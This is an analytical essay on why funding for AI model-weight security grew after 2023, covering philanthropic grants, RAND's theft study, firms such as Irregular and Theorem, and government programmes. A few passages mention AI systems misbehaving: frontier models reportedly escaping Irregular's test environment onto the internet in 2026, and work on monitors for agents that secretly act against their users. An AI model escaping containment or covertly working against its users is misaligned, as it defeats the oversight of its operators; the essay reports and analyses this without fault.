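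But theft is a poor way to share power. RAND's study suggests that the attackers most likely to succeed are the intelligence services of the strongest states, which would have no reason to give a stolen model to the public. A second government with the same AI might restrain the first, or the two might race each other and take more risks. Weak security could also benefit criminals and terrorists, who would not restrain anyone.

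Some security work also limits what the owner of an AI can do. Protection against tampering makes it harder for an executive to secretly train a model to obey one person. Access rules can require several people to agree before anyone uses a dangerous ability. Outside inspectors could use secure enclaves or zero-knowledge proofs to check what a company has built. The OpenMined and Illinois grants, which make up 60 percent of the narrow total, fund this kind of inspection.

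Other measures, such as isolated networks and strict compartmentalization, have the opposite effect because they reduce the number of employees who know what a model is doing, so fewer people can object or warn the public. A funder can reduce this danger by supporting outside inspection alongside stronger security, but it cannot force a company to let the inspectors in.

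## Security money from investors, companies and governments

Investors, AI companies and the British government have also paid for AI security. In September 2025, the start-up Irregular announced venture funding of more than four times the $19.2 million that Open Philanthropy had put into protecting AI systems through its published grants. However, most of the non-philanthropic money has gone to testing what AI models can do or to using AI to defend other software, and much less has visibly gone to protecting model weights.

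### Irregular

Dan Lahav and Omer Nevo founded Irregular in 2023 as Pattern Labs. According to Calcalist's *Secret AI startup Irregular surfaces with $80M to test artificial intelligence limits*, Lahav had been an AI researcher at IBM, and Nevo had managed AI projects at Google Research. Lahav also co-wrote RAND's study of model weights, which helped define a problem that Irregular could later sell services to address.

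Irregular's $6.8 million grant from February 2024 was for two years, according to Open Philanthropy's *Pattern Labs*. If an employee cost $250,000 a year, the grant would have paid for about 13 people over that period. Irregular had only 25 employees in September 2025, so the grant could have covered a large part of its early costs.

On 17 September 2025, Irregular (2025) announced that it had raised $80 million in funding led by Sequoia Capital and Redpoint Ventures. Sequoia had invested $30 million in a first round, and a second round of about $50 million followed a few weeks later. The law firm Wilson Sonsini (2025), which advised Irregular, described the full amount as seed and Series A funding, the first two stages of venture capital. Open Philanthropy therefore probably paid before any large investor did.

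By then Irregular was earning millions of dollars a year, and its customers included OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK government. The company tests whether AI models can carry out attacks, for example by getting past antivirus software, and how well the models withstand attackers. OpenAI cited Irregular's tests in safety reports on several models, including GPT-5. Anthropic used Irregular's scoring method, SOLVE, to assess the hacking risks of Claude 4.

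Irregular has also worked on protecting weights, and wrote a paper with Anthropic on using confidential computing to do so. RAND had considered that technology promising but not ready in 2024. Irregular did not say how much of its revenue came from each kind of work, but most of its examples of customer work were tests of models. Sequoia Capital's *Partnering with Irregular* gives a broader reason for investing, which is that AI is changing how all businesses work, including their security. A handful of AI companies would be a small market for a venture-backed firm, so Irregular has good reason to look for other customers.

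In the summer of 2026, models from Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI got out of Irregular's test environment and onto the internet. Globes' *Irregular raising funds at $1.5b valuation* (2026) reported that Irregular accepted part of the blame, because it had misconfigured an internet connection, but said its customers' software had contributed. The incidents do not seem to have deterred investors. By 23 September, Irregular was negotiating a new funding round led by Thrive Capital and Greenoaks Capital at a $1.5 billion valuation, though the terms were not final.

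Omer Nevo said in Globes' *Israel's Irregular at center of tech giants' hacking storm* (2026) that Irregular's clients had all stayed and wanted it to lead joint research on what to do next. It had 50 employees and was attracting more job candidates. He had an obvious interest in saying this, but the investors had read the same news. The new round suggests that this kind of testing no longer needs charitable funding, but it is much weaker evidence that Irregular does the testing well.

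### Theorem

Theorem began as a research nonprofit with Open Philanthropy's support and then became a start-up. Coefficient Giving presents it as an example of successful philanthropy but does not say how much money Theorem received. The company was part of the spring 2025 group at Y Combinator, which invests in very young start-ups.

Theorem works on formal verification, mathematically proving that a program does what its specification requires. This used to take too much work for most software. According to VentureBeat's *Theorem wants to stop AI-written bugs before they ship*, engineers often needed eight lines of proof for each line of code. Jason Gross, one of Theorem's founders, had worked on verified cryptographic software at MIT that took an estimated 15 person-years. Theorem uses AI to write the proofs.

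One of Theorem's customers had a slow, unreliable program and a 1,500-page description of what it should do. Theorem reduced the description to a few hundred lines that a computer could run, produced a program 100 times as fast, and checked that it behaved as described. The customer put all 16,000 lines of the new program into use without anybody reviewing them by hand.

Verification is mainly a way to make software in general more reliable. It can also help an AI company, because thieves often get in through software flaws. Theorem's method found a bug that Anthropic's testing had missed. But a proof covers only what its specification covers, which was the problem with Arbital's password machine, and verification doesn't protect against a bribed employee.

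Khosla Ventures led a $6 million seed round for Theorem, which had four employees at the time. Theorem planned to use some of the money to enter new industries, such as robotics, cryptocurrency and drug synthesis. That may be good business, but it would take some of the small team's time away from AI safety. Theorem has continued to do work that benefits the public. In Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026), the two companies described how Claude had proved security properties of 123 open-source software libraries, finding bugs that people had missed for years.

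Axiom, which has a similar product, raised $200 million from other investors in March 2026 to prove that AI-written code is safe to use, according to SiliconANGLE's *Verifiable AI startup Axiom raises $200M to prove AI-generated code is safe* (2026). That is 33 times Theorem's seed round. Investors might still not have supported Theorem when it was a nonprofit, because AI was much worse at writing proofs then and there was less AI-written code to check.

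Ordinary cybersecurity attracts investors just as easily. *Method Security raises $140M at a $1.4B valuation* (Stanciuc, 3 December 2026) reports on a company that uses AI to test its customers' defences as an attacker would. The $140M round is about seven times the total of Open Philanthropy's published grants for protecting AI systems.

### Grant programmes run by AI companies

OpenAI started its Cybersecurity Grant Program in 2023 with $1 million and later added API credits, which pay for the use of its models. Of the 16 kinds of project OpenAI suggested, 15 were about defending software and networks in general, for example by finding flaws in code, sorting alarms or setting traps for intruders. The other was confidential computing on graphics chips, which could help protect model weights because most AI models run on those chips.

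The grants came in multiples of $10,000, so the original $1 million could support at most 100 projects. OpenAI's *Cybersecurity Grant Program application* mentions thousands of applications in previous rounds. Many people evidently wanted money for this work, though some may have mainly wanted free use of the models.

API credits also help some kinds of security work more than others. They are useful to a researcher who wants a model to search code for flaws, but less useful to an engineer building a device to limit how fast data can leave a data centre, who mostly needs hardware and a salary.

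The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group founded by leading AI companies, manages a larger programme called the AI Safety Fund. The fund began in October 2023 and has more than $10 million, according to the Forum's *AI Safety Fund*. Its contributors include Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, as well as philanthropists such as Jaan Tallinn.

In December 2025 the AI Safety Fund announced 11 grants, chosen from over 100 proposals and worth more than $5 million in total. Three of the projects in the Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* are about cyberattacks. Morgan State University is comparing how people perform in cyber operations with and without AI. Nemesys Insights is studying how much AI helps people with industrial control systems, and the University of Illinois is evaluating the risks of AI agents that can operate a computer.

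None of the 11 projects aims to prevent the theft of weights. The closest is probably Apollo Research's work on detecting AI agents that secretly work against their users, since an AI company could use such monitors on its own systems. A joint fund would be a convenient way for rival companies to pay for protections they all need, but they may prefer to do that work themselves because outside researchers would have to learn something about their defences.

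The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, could spend far more than any of these programmes. It has promised $25 billion for curing diseases and "AI resilience". According to The Next Web's *The OpenAI Foundation plans to spend at least $1 billion this year*, the promise dates from OpenAI's restructuring in October 2025, which gave the Foundation a large stake in the business.

In March 2026 the OpenAI Foundation said it expected to invest at least $1 billion over the next year in work on diseases, AI resilience, jobs and community programmes. Just 2 percent of that, or $20 million, would exceed Open Philanthropy's published grants for protecting AI systems. But the Foundation describes its aim as helping "make society resilient", which could include defending hospitals and power grids without protecting model weights.

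The OpenAI Foundation's early grants went to areas other than security. Its *Update on the People-First AI Fund* describes $50 million for nonprofits, most of which went to 208 community organisations in December 2025. Counting the $1 billion, or any fixed share of it, as security funding would be a mistake until the Foundation says what it has spent the money on.

### Britain's renamed institute

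The UK's AI Security Institute opened a £5 million Challenge Fund on 5 March 2025, 19 days after changing its name from the AI Safety Institute. Researchers could apply for £50,000 to £200,000, so the fund could support 25 to 100 projects.

The UK government's *Cutting-Edge Research on AI Security bolstered with new Challenge Fund* mentions protecting critical systems, preventing misuse and keeping people in control of AI that acts on its own. Ian Hogarth, chair of the AI Security Institute, also mentioned alignment, which he called one of the "key open questions in technical AI safety". Most of these topics would also have fitted the institute's former name, the AI Safety Institute.

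The institute had already chosen 20 projects for an earlier programme, the Systemic AI Safety Grants. AI Security Institute's *Grants* says that these projects were meant to help society withstand AI failures, and gives financial markets, healthcare and energy grids as examples. The description of the Challenge Fund uses the same three examples but puts more emphasis on people who try to get round a model's safeguards, which is a security problem. Neither description mentions the theft of model weights, but the Challenge Fund accepted proposals on other subjects, so a researcher could have suggested a way to protect weights.

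The name therefore seems to have changed how the institute presented its funding more than the subjects it funded. Descriptions are weaker evidence than the finished projects would be, because the institute could have favoured applicants with security backgrounds. But it would probably have mentioned weight security when it invited proposals if it had wanted to start funding it.

The fund was open only to universities and nonprofits, so Theorem could have applied in its original form but not as a start-up. Companies such as Irregular can still receive public money by selling services to the government. The fund also normally paid monthly in arrears, which is hard for a small nonprofit with no savings.

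### Would somebody else have paid?

The Challenge Fund gave priority to research that would not happen without its support. Philanthropists also have to consider whether their money is needed, because AI companies have commercial reasons to guard their weights. A donor who pays for something a company would have bought anyway only saves the company money.

Suppose the theft of a model would cost its owner $1 billion and everyone else $9 billion, and a new protection would reduce the chance of theft by 2 percentage points. On average, the protection would save the company $20 million and save everyone, including the company, $200 million. The company should buy it without help if it costs $15 million, but has no commercial reason to buy it at $50 million, even though it is worth far more than that to society.

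A donor would usually do better to fund research that makes the protection cheaper than to give the company $30 million to make up the difference. If a $5 million project cut the price from $50 million to $18 million, the company would have a reason to buy the protection, and so might its competitors. This is the best argument for funding standards, prototypes and shared designs instead of a company's own security team.

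There is good evidence that AI companies pay for ordinary security themselves. Anthropic introduced more than 100 controls in 2025 and later delayed a training run partly to improve security. OpenAI and Anthropic pay Irregular for tests. A grant to buy physical security keys for any of these AI companies would mostly have saved its shareholders money.

Companies have less reason to defend against the most capable states. Anthropic's 2025 standard did not promise to stop a state-backed attack aimed specifically at the company. If foreign spies copied a model and used it in secret, the company might lose no customers, while people in other countries might face a much more capable opponent. The company still has a weak incentive to defend itself, because it would be harmed if the thieves passed the model to a competitor or sabotaged the original.

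It is hard to predict which work companies will neglect. Companies sometimes help produce weight security research that their rivals can use, as Anthropic did in its paper with Irregular on confidential computing. A company that says it cannot afford a protection may simply be hoping that someone else will pay for it.

It is unclear whether Pattern Labs needed its grant. The company had few obvious sources of money in early 2024, and Omer Nevo recalled that the world was paying far too little attention to the problem when he and Lahav founded it. The grant may have kept the team together until AI companies wanted its services. But venture investors put in $80 million before the two years were over, and they might have invested a smaller sum earlier if the founders had needed it.

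If investors would have provided the $6.8 million anyway, the grant mainly benefited Irregular's owners, who did not have to sell shares to raise the money. The grant's description does not mention a stake for the funder. At a valuation of $1.5 billion, even a 5 percent stake in Irregular would be worth $75 million, which a philanthropist could spend on security work that has no paying customers. However, as a shareholder, the funder might also have pushed Irregular towards the most profitable work, which isn't necessarily the most useful.

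The case for philanthropy is stronger for research that anyone can read. RAND used gifts to pay for its study of model weights and released it for free, so an investor could not have made money from it directly. An AI company could have paid for a similar study, but it would have had little reason to publish it, and other companies might not have trusted a rival's list of security requirements.

Governments could have paid instead, since protecting a country's industry from foreign spies is normally their job. The US government eventually began work on security standards for AI data centres, but NIST published its draft more than two years after RAND's final report. Philanthropists may have paid for some work that the government would have done later. Doing it earlier was probably worth the money, because secure buildings and chips take a long time to prepare.

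Donors now know more than Open Philanthropy did in 2024 about what others will fund. Investors and AI companies will pay to test how well models hack, and investors will also pay for AI that finds flaws in ordinary software. None of the company or government grants described here was specifically for protecting model weights from the most capable states. Few customers will pay for that level of protection until a government requires it or a company suffers a serious theft.

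## Six explanations of the change, tested against the dates

Funding for protecting AI systems began to grow in 2023. At the same time, AI models were becoming more valuable, companies were writing safety frameworks, RAND was studying the theft of model weights, and philanthropists were spending more on AI. Any of these could explain why security gained money and staff, but each would have produced a different order of events.

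| Case | Date | Who asked for it | Who paid | What it produced | Who has used it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The "security mindset" argument | 2008 to 2023 | Yudkowsky and MIRI | MIRI | Essays, dialogues and a hiring criterion | MIRI |
| The search for a security expert | From February 2018 | Open Philanthropy | Open Philanthropy | No appointment, but a public appeal in 2019 | 80,000 Hours, which made a similar case in 2023 |
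| RAND's study of model weights | Interim report 2023, final report May 2024 | Not public | RAND's donors | 38 attack routes and five security levels | Google DeepMind, Anthropic and the SL5 Task Force |
| The companies' promises | From July 2023 | The White House, then the companies themselves | The companies | Safety frameworks and new controls | The companies, with some duties now in Californian and EU law |
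| The SL5 standard | March 2025 to March 2026 | The task force's founders | Mostly not public | A draft with 43 controls | No known company |
| Open Philanthropy's security grants | About 2021 to 2025 | Its own staff, partly through open calls | Mainly Good Ventures | Secure enclaves, hacking benchmarks and training | AI developers and government institutes, which use Cybench |
| Money from outside philanthropy | 2023 to 2026 | AI companies and the British government | Investors, AI companies and the British government | Tests of AI models and verified software | OpenAI, Anthropic and the British government, as Irregular's customers |

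A few people appear in more than one of these cases. Luke Muehlhauser went from MIRI to Open Philanthropy, and Lisa Thiergart went from MIRI to the SL5 Task Force. Dan Lahav co-wrote RAND's study while running Irregular. Almost all the money came after mid-2023.

The cases differ most in who used the results. AI companies quickly adopted tests, benchmarks and numbered levels, which they could use without slowing their research. The SL5 standard would demand far more of them, and it has no known user.

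### Models became worth stealing

If this explanation is right, security spending should have followed improvements in AI models, and the models' owners should have been among the first to act. The dates fit fairly well. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 and GPT-4 in March 2023, and seven companies promised to protect their model weights that July.

American officials were also worried about theft by foreign states. The director of the FBI said China's hacking programme was larger than those of every other major nation combined. In early 2024 the Attorney General announced the arrest of a Chinese national over the theft of important AI code from Google in 2022 and 2023.

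Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, cited both in his book-length essay *Situational Awareness*. *AI Timelines and National Security* (Kannegieter, 2024) gives its release date as 4 June 2024. In the essay's security chapter, *Lock Down the Labs*, Aschenbrenner wrote that leading AI companies protected their secrets about as well as an ordinary start-up, and that thousands of people could see the most important ones, with almost no background checks. He was most afraid that China would steal an AI capable of doing AI research. China could then use it to build better systems, and the United States and China would have to race ahead without time for safety work.

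However, Aschenbrenner also wrote that securing weights didn't matter "that much right now", because China would gain little from GPT-4 without the methods used to make it. He still wanted companies to start immediately, because future models would be worth more and secure hardware and data centres take years to build. Open Philanthropy had reasoned in much the same way when it began its search in 2018. The rising value of models therefore explains why companies and governments became interested after 2022, but not why Open Philanthropy was interested much earlier.

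It also doesn't explain why most of the work was on weights. Aschenbrenner thought algorithmic secrets were more urgent, because companies were already developing the methods that future models would depend on. RAND studied weights first and published its report on algorithmic insights only in July 2026. Weights were easier to guard, and that seems to have mattered more than which secret a thief would have valued most at the time.

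The essay came too late to have started the change. Companies had made their first promises almost a year earlier, and Aschenbrenner recommended RAND's report as the best public source on the subject. The essay may have influenced what happened next. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), which drew on interviews with more than 100 specialists, credits him with bringing the idea of a national AI project into the mainstream. Sella Nevo's proposal for a government programme to reach SL5 also dates from 2025.

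*Against Aschenbrenner* argued that presenting AI as a matter of national security, as Aschenbrenner did, makes the dangerous contest between countries he described more likely. Kannegieter questioned the assumptions behind his claim that AI as capable as a person might arrive by 2027. If these critics were right, part of the alarm about theft came from persuasive writing rather than a change in what models were worth.

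### Companies asked for help

Requests for help came years before the money. In 2019 Zabel and Muehlhauser reported that some organisations would hire security specialists immediately if they could find them. They also thanked OpenAI staff for comments on their appeal. By 2023, AI companies were often telling 80,000 Hours that security jobs were hard to fill. Yet Open Philanthropy's published grants include very little for security before late 2023.

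The companies mostly wanted to hire people, and they could pay for that themselves. Later they also bought tests from Irregular and let their staff advise RAND and the SL5 Task Force. Nothing public suggests they asked RAND for its study. They made their first promises about model weights in an agreement with the White House.

Aschenbrenner claimed that most leading American AI companies had rejected basic security measures if these required any sacrifice. He had worked at one of them, but he was also campaigning for stricter security. The two accounts are compatible, since a company can want good security staff and still reject their advice when it would slow research.

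Demand from companies best explains investors' interest, since Irregular already had AI companies as paying customers when it announced its venture funding. It explains much less about philanthropy, because people already wanted more security staff in 2019, before the grants began.

### The same people kept pressing

If persistent grantmakers caused the change, the same people should appear before and after it, and their influence should have grown before the money arrived. Muehlhauser fits this best. He co-wrote the 2019 appeal, and Good Ventures recorded that he was leading Open Philanthropy's AI governance grants when he recommended the first gift to RAND in April 2023. He still leads the AI governance team.

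Claire Zabel, who wrote the appeal with Muehlhauser, now leads Short Timelines Special Projects, a team that looks for work that would be especially important if very powerful AI arrived soon. Coefficient Giving says the team can start new projects, recruit founders and work with companies, but its description of the team does not mention information security. Zabel and Muehlhauser both cared about security and both gained authority, but only Muehlhauser's rise visibly led to funding for security.

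Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, also took up the subject in December 2022, shortly before the grants began to grow. *Racing through a minefield* (Karnofsky, 2022) described a contest between cautious and incautious AI developers. Karnofsky's worry, as in the 2019 appeal, was that theft would wipe out a careful developer's lead.

Two months later, in *What AI companies can do today to help*, Karnofsky asked companies to put more into security than their commercial interests required. He suggested hiring some people for everyday protection and others to experiment with unusual defences that might be needed later. He disclosed that his wife worked at Anthropic and owned shares in it and in OpenAI. He later joined Anthropic, according to 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*. These ties are a possible source of bias, although spending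 more on security than is good for business would be unlikely to benefit the companies' shareholders.

In a 2023 interview with 80,000 Hours, Karnofsky named information security as one of four main ways to reduce the risks of AI. The others were alignment research, standards with monitoring, and a successful, careful AI company. When he tried to imagine futures in which AI turned out well, almost none of them involved someone malicious stealing the weights.

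The interviewer, Rob Wiblin, objected that a government would happily spend even $1 billion on a theft. Karnofsky answered that very difficult operations often fail. A state might need several attempts, and the delay could give the defenders months to build something better. Security was therefore worth improving even if nobody could make it perfect.

The timing suggests that Karnofsky and Muehlhauser's influence contributed. In April 2023, two months after Karnofsky's advice to companies, 80,000 Hours made information security a priority career and Open Philanthropy made its first gift to RAND. But both men were already influential between 2019 and 2022, when little happened, so something else must have changed, either how urgent they thought the problem was or what they could fund.

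A theory from sociology suggests what was missing. Frickel and Gross (2005), in *A general theory of scientific/intellectual movements*, proposed four conditions that help a new movement to form and succeed:

- People with high status are dissatisfied with the way their field is going.
- The movement can get money, jobs and other resources.
- Its members have places where they regularly meet possible recruits.
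- They explain their ideas in a way that matters to the people they want to persuade.

The 2019 appeal for security careers met three of these conditions. It came from employees of the largest funder in AI safety, which was ready to pay for at least one specialist, and it explained security in terms of the catastrophes its readers already worried about. But these employees had few places to meet recruits. Interested readers could fill in a form, and later join a Facebook group. By the end of 2025 there were bootcamps, a fellowship and a task force in which security engineers worked with people from AI safety for weeks or months at a time.

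Muehlhauser knew this theory well. Four years before the search began, he had interviewed Scott Frickel, who helped develop it (Muehlhauser 2014, *Scott Frickel on intellectual movements*). Frickel told him that ideas succeed when their supporters build networks and alliances, and that being right is not enough. There is no evidence that Muehlhauser used this as a plan for security.

The theory is also loose enough to fit many histories. Understanding Society's *Mechanisms and intellectual movements* (2014) objected that Frickel and Gross mostly list helpful conditions and say little about how these produce success in a particular case. Their theory also concerns movements that meet resistance from colleagues. Security work was short of people and money, but it is hard to find anyone in AI safety who thought companies should leave their models unprotected.

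### RAND made the problem recognisable

If a respected institution was decisive, most promises and grants should have come after its report and referred to it. But the White House commitments, Anthropic's first safety framework and the grant to Pattern Labs all came before RAND's final report of May 2024. The interim report could have influenced some of them, but not the commitments and framework that Anthropic and other companies were already preparing when it appeared.

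The RAND report had a clearer effect on later security work. Google DeepMind's first safety framework had its own security levels from 0 to 4, and Aschenbrenner noted that the company placed itself at 0. By February 2025, the company's framework used RAND's scale. The SL5 Task Force, which began the next month, took its name and goal from the report.

The sociologist Andrew Abbott's 1988 book on the professions offers a way to understand this. According to a review with the same title, *The system of professions*, Abbott saw professions as competing for control of problems they know how to solve. A profession can take over new problems because it has abstract knowledge, meaning general principles that apply beyond the cases where people learned them. New technology can also create problems that no profession controls yet.

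RAND's study of weight theft turned individual break-ins into general classes of attacker, so a security engineer who had never worked on AI could see that guarding weights was a familiar kind of job. Security engineers had hardly any competition for this work, though Abbott would lead us to expect a rival profession. Alignment researchers admired the security mindset and had not tried to take over protecting files.

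The case is unusual because a research organisation, with help from philanthropists, defined the new area of work, rather than the security profession seeking it out. In October 2025, Coefficient Giving, then called Open Philanthropy, listed "comprehensive threat modeling for model weight security" among the work it had supported, and named RAND as a recipient. RAND's influence is therefore partly a result of the grantmakers' funding, which makes it difficult to treat RAND and the grantmakers as separate causes.

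The kind of contest Abbott described is more likely over AI systems that act against their operators. Alignment researchers want to prevent such behaviour, AI control researchers want to limit the damage it does, and security engineers already have methods for dealing with dishonest insiders.

### Levels gave people something to plan for

RAND's reputation and its numbered levels arrived together, so it is hard to tell which mattered more. Anthropic introduced its own AI Safety Levels in September 2023, eight months before RAND's final report, and they led the company to add many new controls. This suggests that levels can be useful without RAND's reputation behind them, though it is a fairly easy test because Anthropic already wanted to improve its security.

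Security levels clearly helped people plan. The SL5 Task Force, for example, could work backwards from SL5 to the buildings and chips that level would require.

There is less evidence that the levels attracted money. Open Philanthropy's two largest grants for protecting AI systems went to Pattern Labs, before the final report, and to OpenMined, for outside testing rather than for reaching a particular level. The only published funding for the organisation behind the SL5 standard is a small sum that the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended in 2026. Funders may have found the levels helpful in private discussions, but their published grants do not show it.

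### The whole budget grew

Security funding might also have grown simply because AI safety had more money for everything. In that case, security grants should have grown about as fast as other AI safety grants. AI safety funding was growing. Open Philanthropy said in a 2025 job advertisement that its technical safety team had made $40 million in grants in 2024 and expected to make more than $130 million in 2025.

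Open Philanthropy's security grants do not seem to have grown as fast as its AI commitments. Including grants for hacking benchmarks and to Palisade, security grants with known or probable dates total $14.3 million for 2024 and $6.1 million for 2025. Another $13.7 million has no exact date. Even if all of that belongs to 2025, security grants grew by 39 percent, while AI commitments more than doubled.

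This result depends heavily on one grant, the $6.8 million for Pattern Labs. Without it, the 2024 figure would be only $7.5 million, and security funding could have grown faster than everything else. Open Philanthropy may also have made grants later in 2025 that it had not yet published. The figures are a reason to doubt that security funding rose automatically with the budget, but they don't rule it out.

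Growth explains the hacking benchmarks, which came out of general open calls, but not the OpenMined grant or the gifts to RAND, because somebody had to choose those recipients.

Security funding also had plenty of room to grow without taking money from other work. Coefficient Giving estimated that philanthropists spent $9 billion to $15 billion on climate change in 2023, about 20 times what they spent on AI safety and security in 2024. That implies they spent roughly $450 million to $750 million on AI safety and security. Open Philanthropy's $14.3 million for security in 2024 was only 2 or 3 percent of that, though other funders may also have paid for security work.

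### Was security really sidelined?

All six explanations assume that AI safety neglected security until about 2023. That is less certain given that Open Philanthropy searched for a security expert in 2018 and could not find one. Karnofsky told 80,000 Hours that he had never seen "such a hiring nightmare". When he asked one security professional to look out for candidates, the person laughed because everybody asked for the same thing.

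Few people seem to have argued against the work. In 80,000 Hours' *15 expert takes on infosec in the age of AI*, Tantum Collins discusses why information security might be the rare issue on which everyone agrees. But Wiblin recalled making the case for the work years earlier to Bruce Schneier, who named the security mindset, and finding him rather sceptical.

People also told Karnofsky that alignment was a strange problem that needed unusual researchers, whereas AI companies could hire security experts from the existing industry. On this view, donors should fund alignment research and leave companies to pay for their own security. Karnofsky replied that companies were finding it extremely hard to hire good security people, and that a team had to start years in advance because it couldn't make a company secure overnight.

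*Boundary-Work and the Demarcation of Science from Non-Science*, by the sociologist Thomas Gieryn (1983), examines how people draw lines like this one. It describes the speeches of John Tyndall, who wanted more public money for science in Victorian Britain. Tyndall praised science as practical and based on observation when he compared it with religion, but as theoretical and seeking knowledge without regard to profit when he compared it with engineering. Gieryn called this "boundary-work", which means describing a field in whatever way best separates it from its rivals for authority and money. He did not think Tyndall was being dishonest, because science really is both practical and theoretical.

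The early writing on the security mindset drew a similar line. Yudkowsky and his colleagues brought the security professional's way of thinking into alignment research but treated the professional's actual work as a backup. Alignment gained prestige from the comparison, while donors got no particular reason to pay for security engineers. MIRI needed donations for its own research, but it also had a serious argument for its order of priorities, and there is no sign that it tried to keep money away from security. Gieryn's idea describes the effect of the line well but explains less about why MIRI drew it.

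A shortage of people does not fully excuse the funders either. Open Philanthropy could have paid to train people or split up the job soon after its search failed, instead of years later. Karnofsky said part of him thought the effective altruism community had "kind of screwed up" by not emphasising security more. He was not sure the world would have been better if the community had spent ten years on security and neglected alignment instead, but he thought a more even balance would probably have been better.

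Security was therefore "sidelined" from 2019 to 2022 in the sense that it was a low priority, but people in AI safety did not reject the work or think it unimportant. It stayed a low priority in people's thinking for longer than it did in budgets. In 2025, the LessWrong post *Implications of the AI Security Gap* complained that many people in AI safety had still not considered what weak security at AI companies meant for their own plans. One of its examples was that protecting against states would slow safety research as well as everything else.
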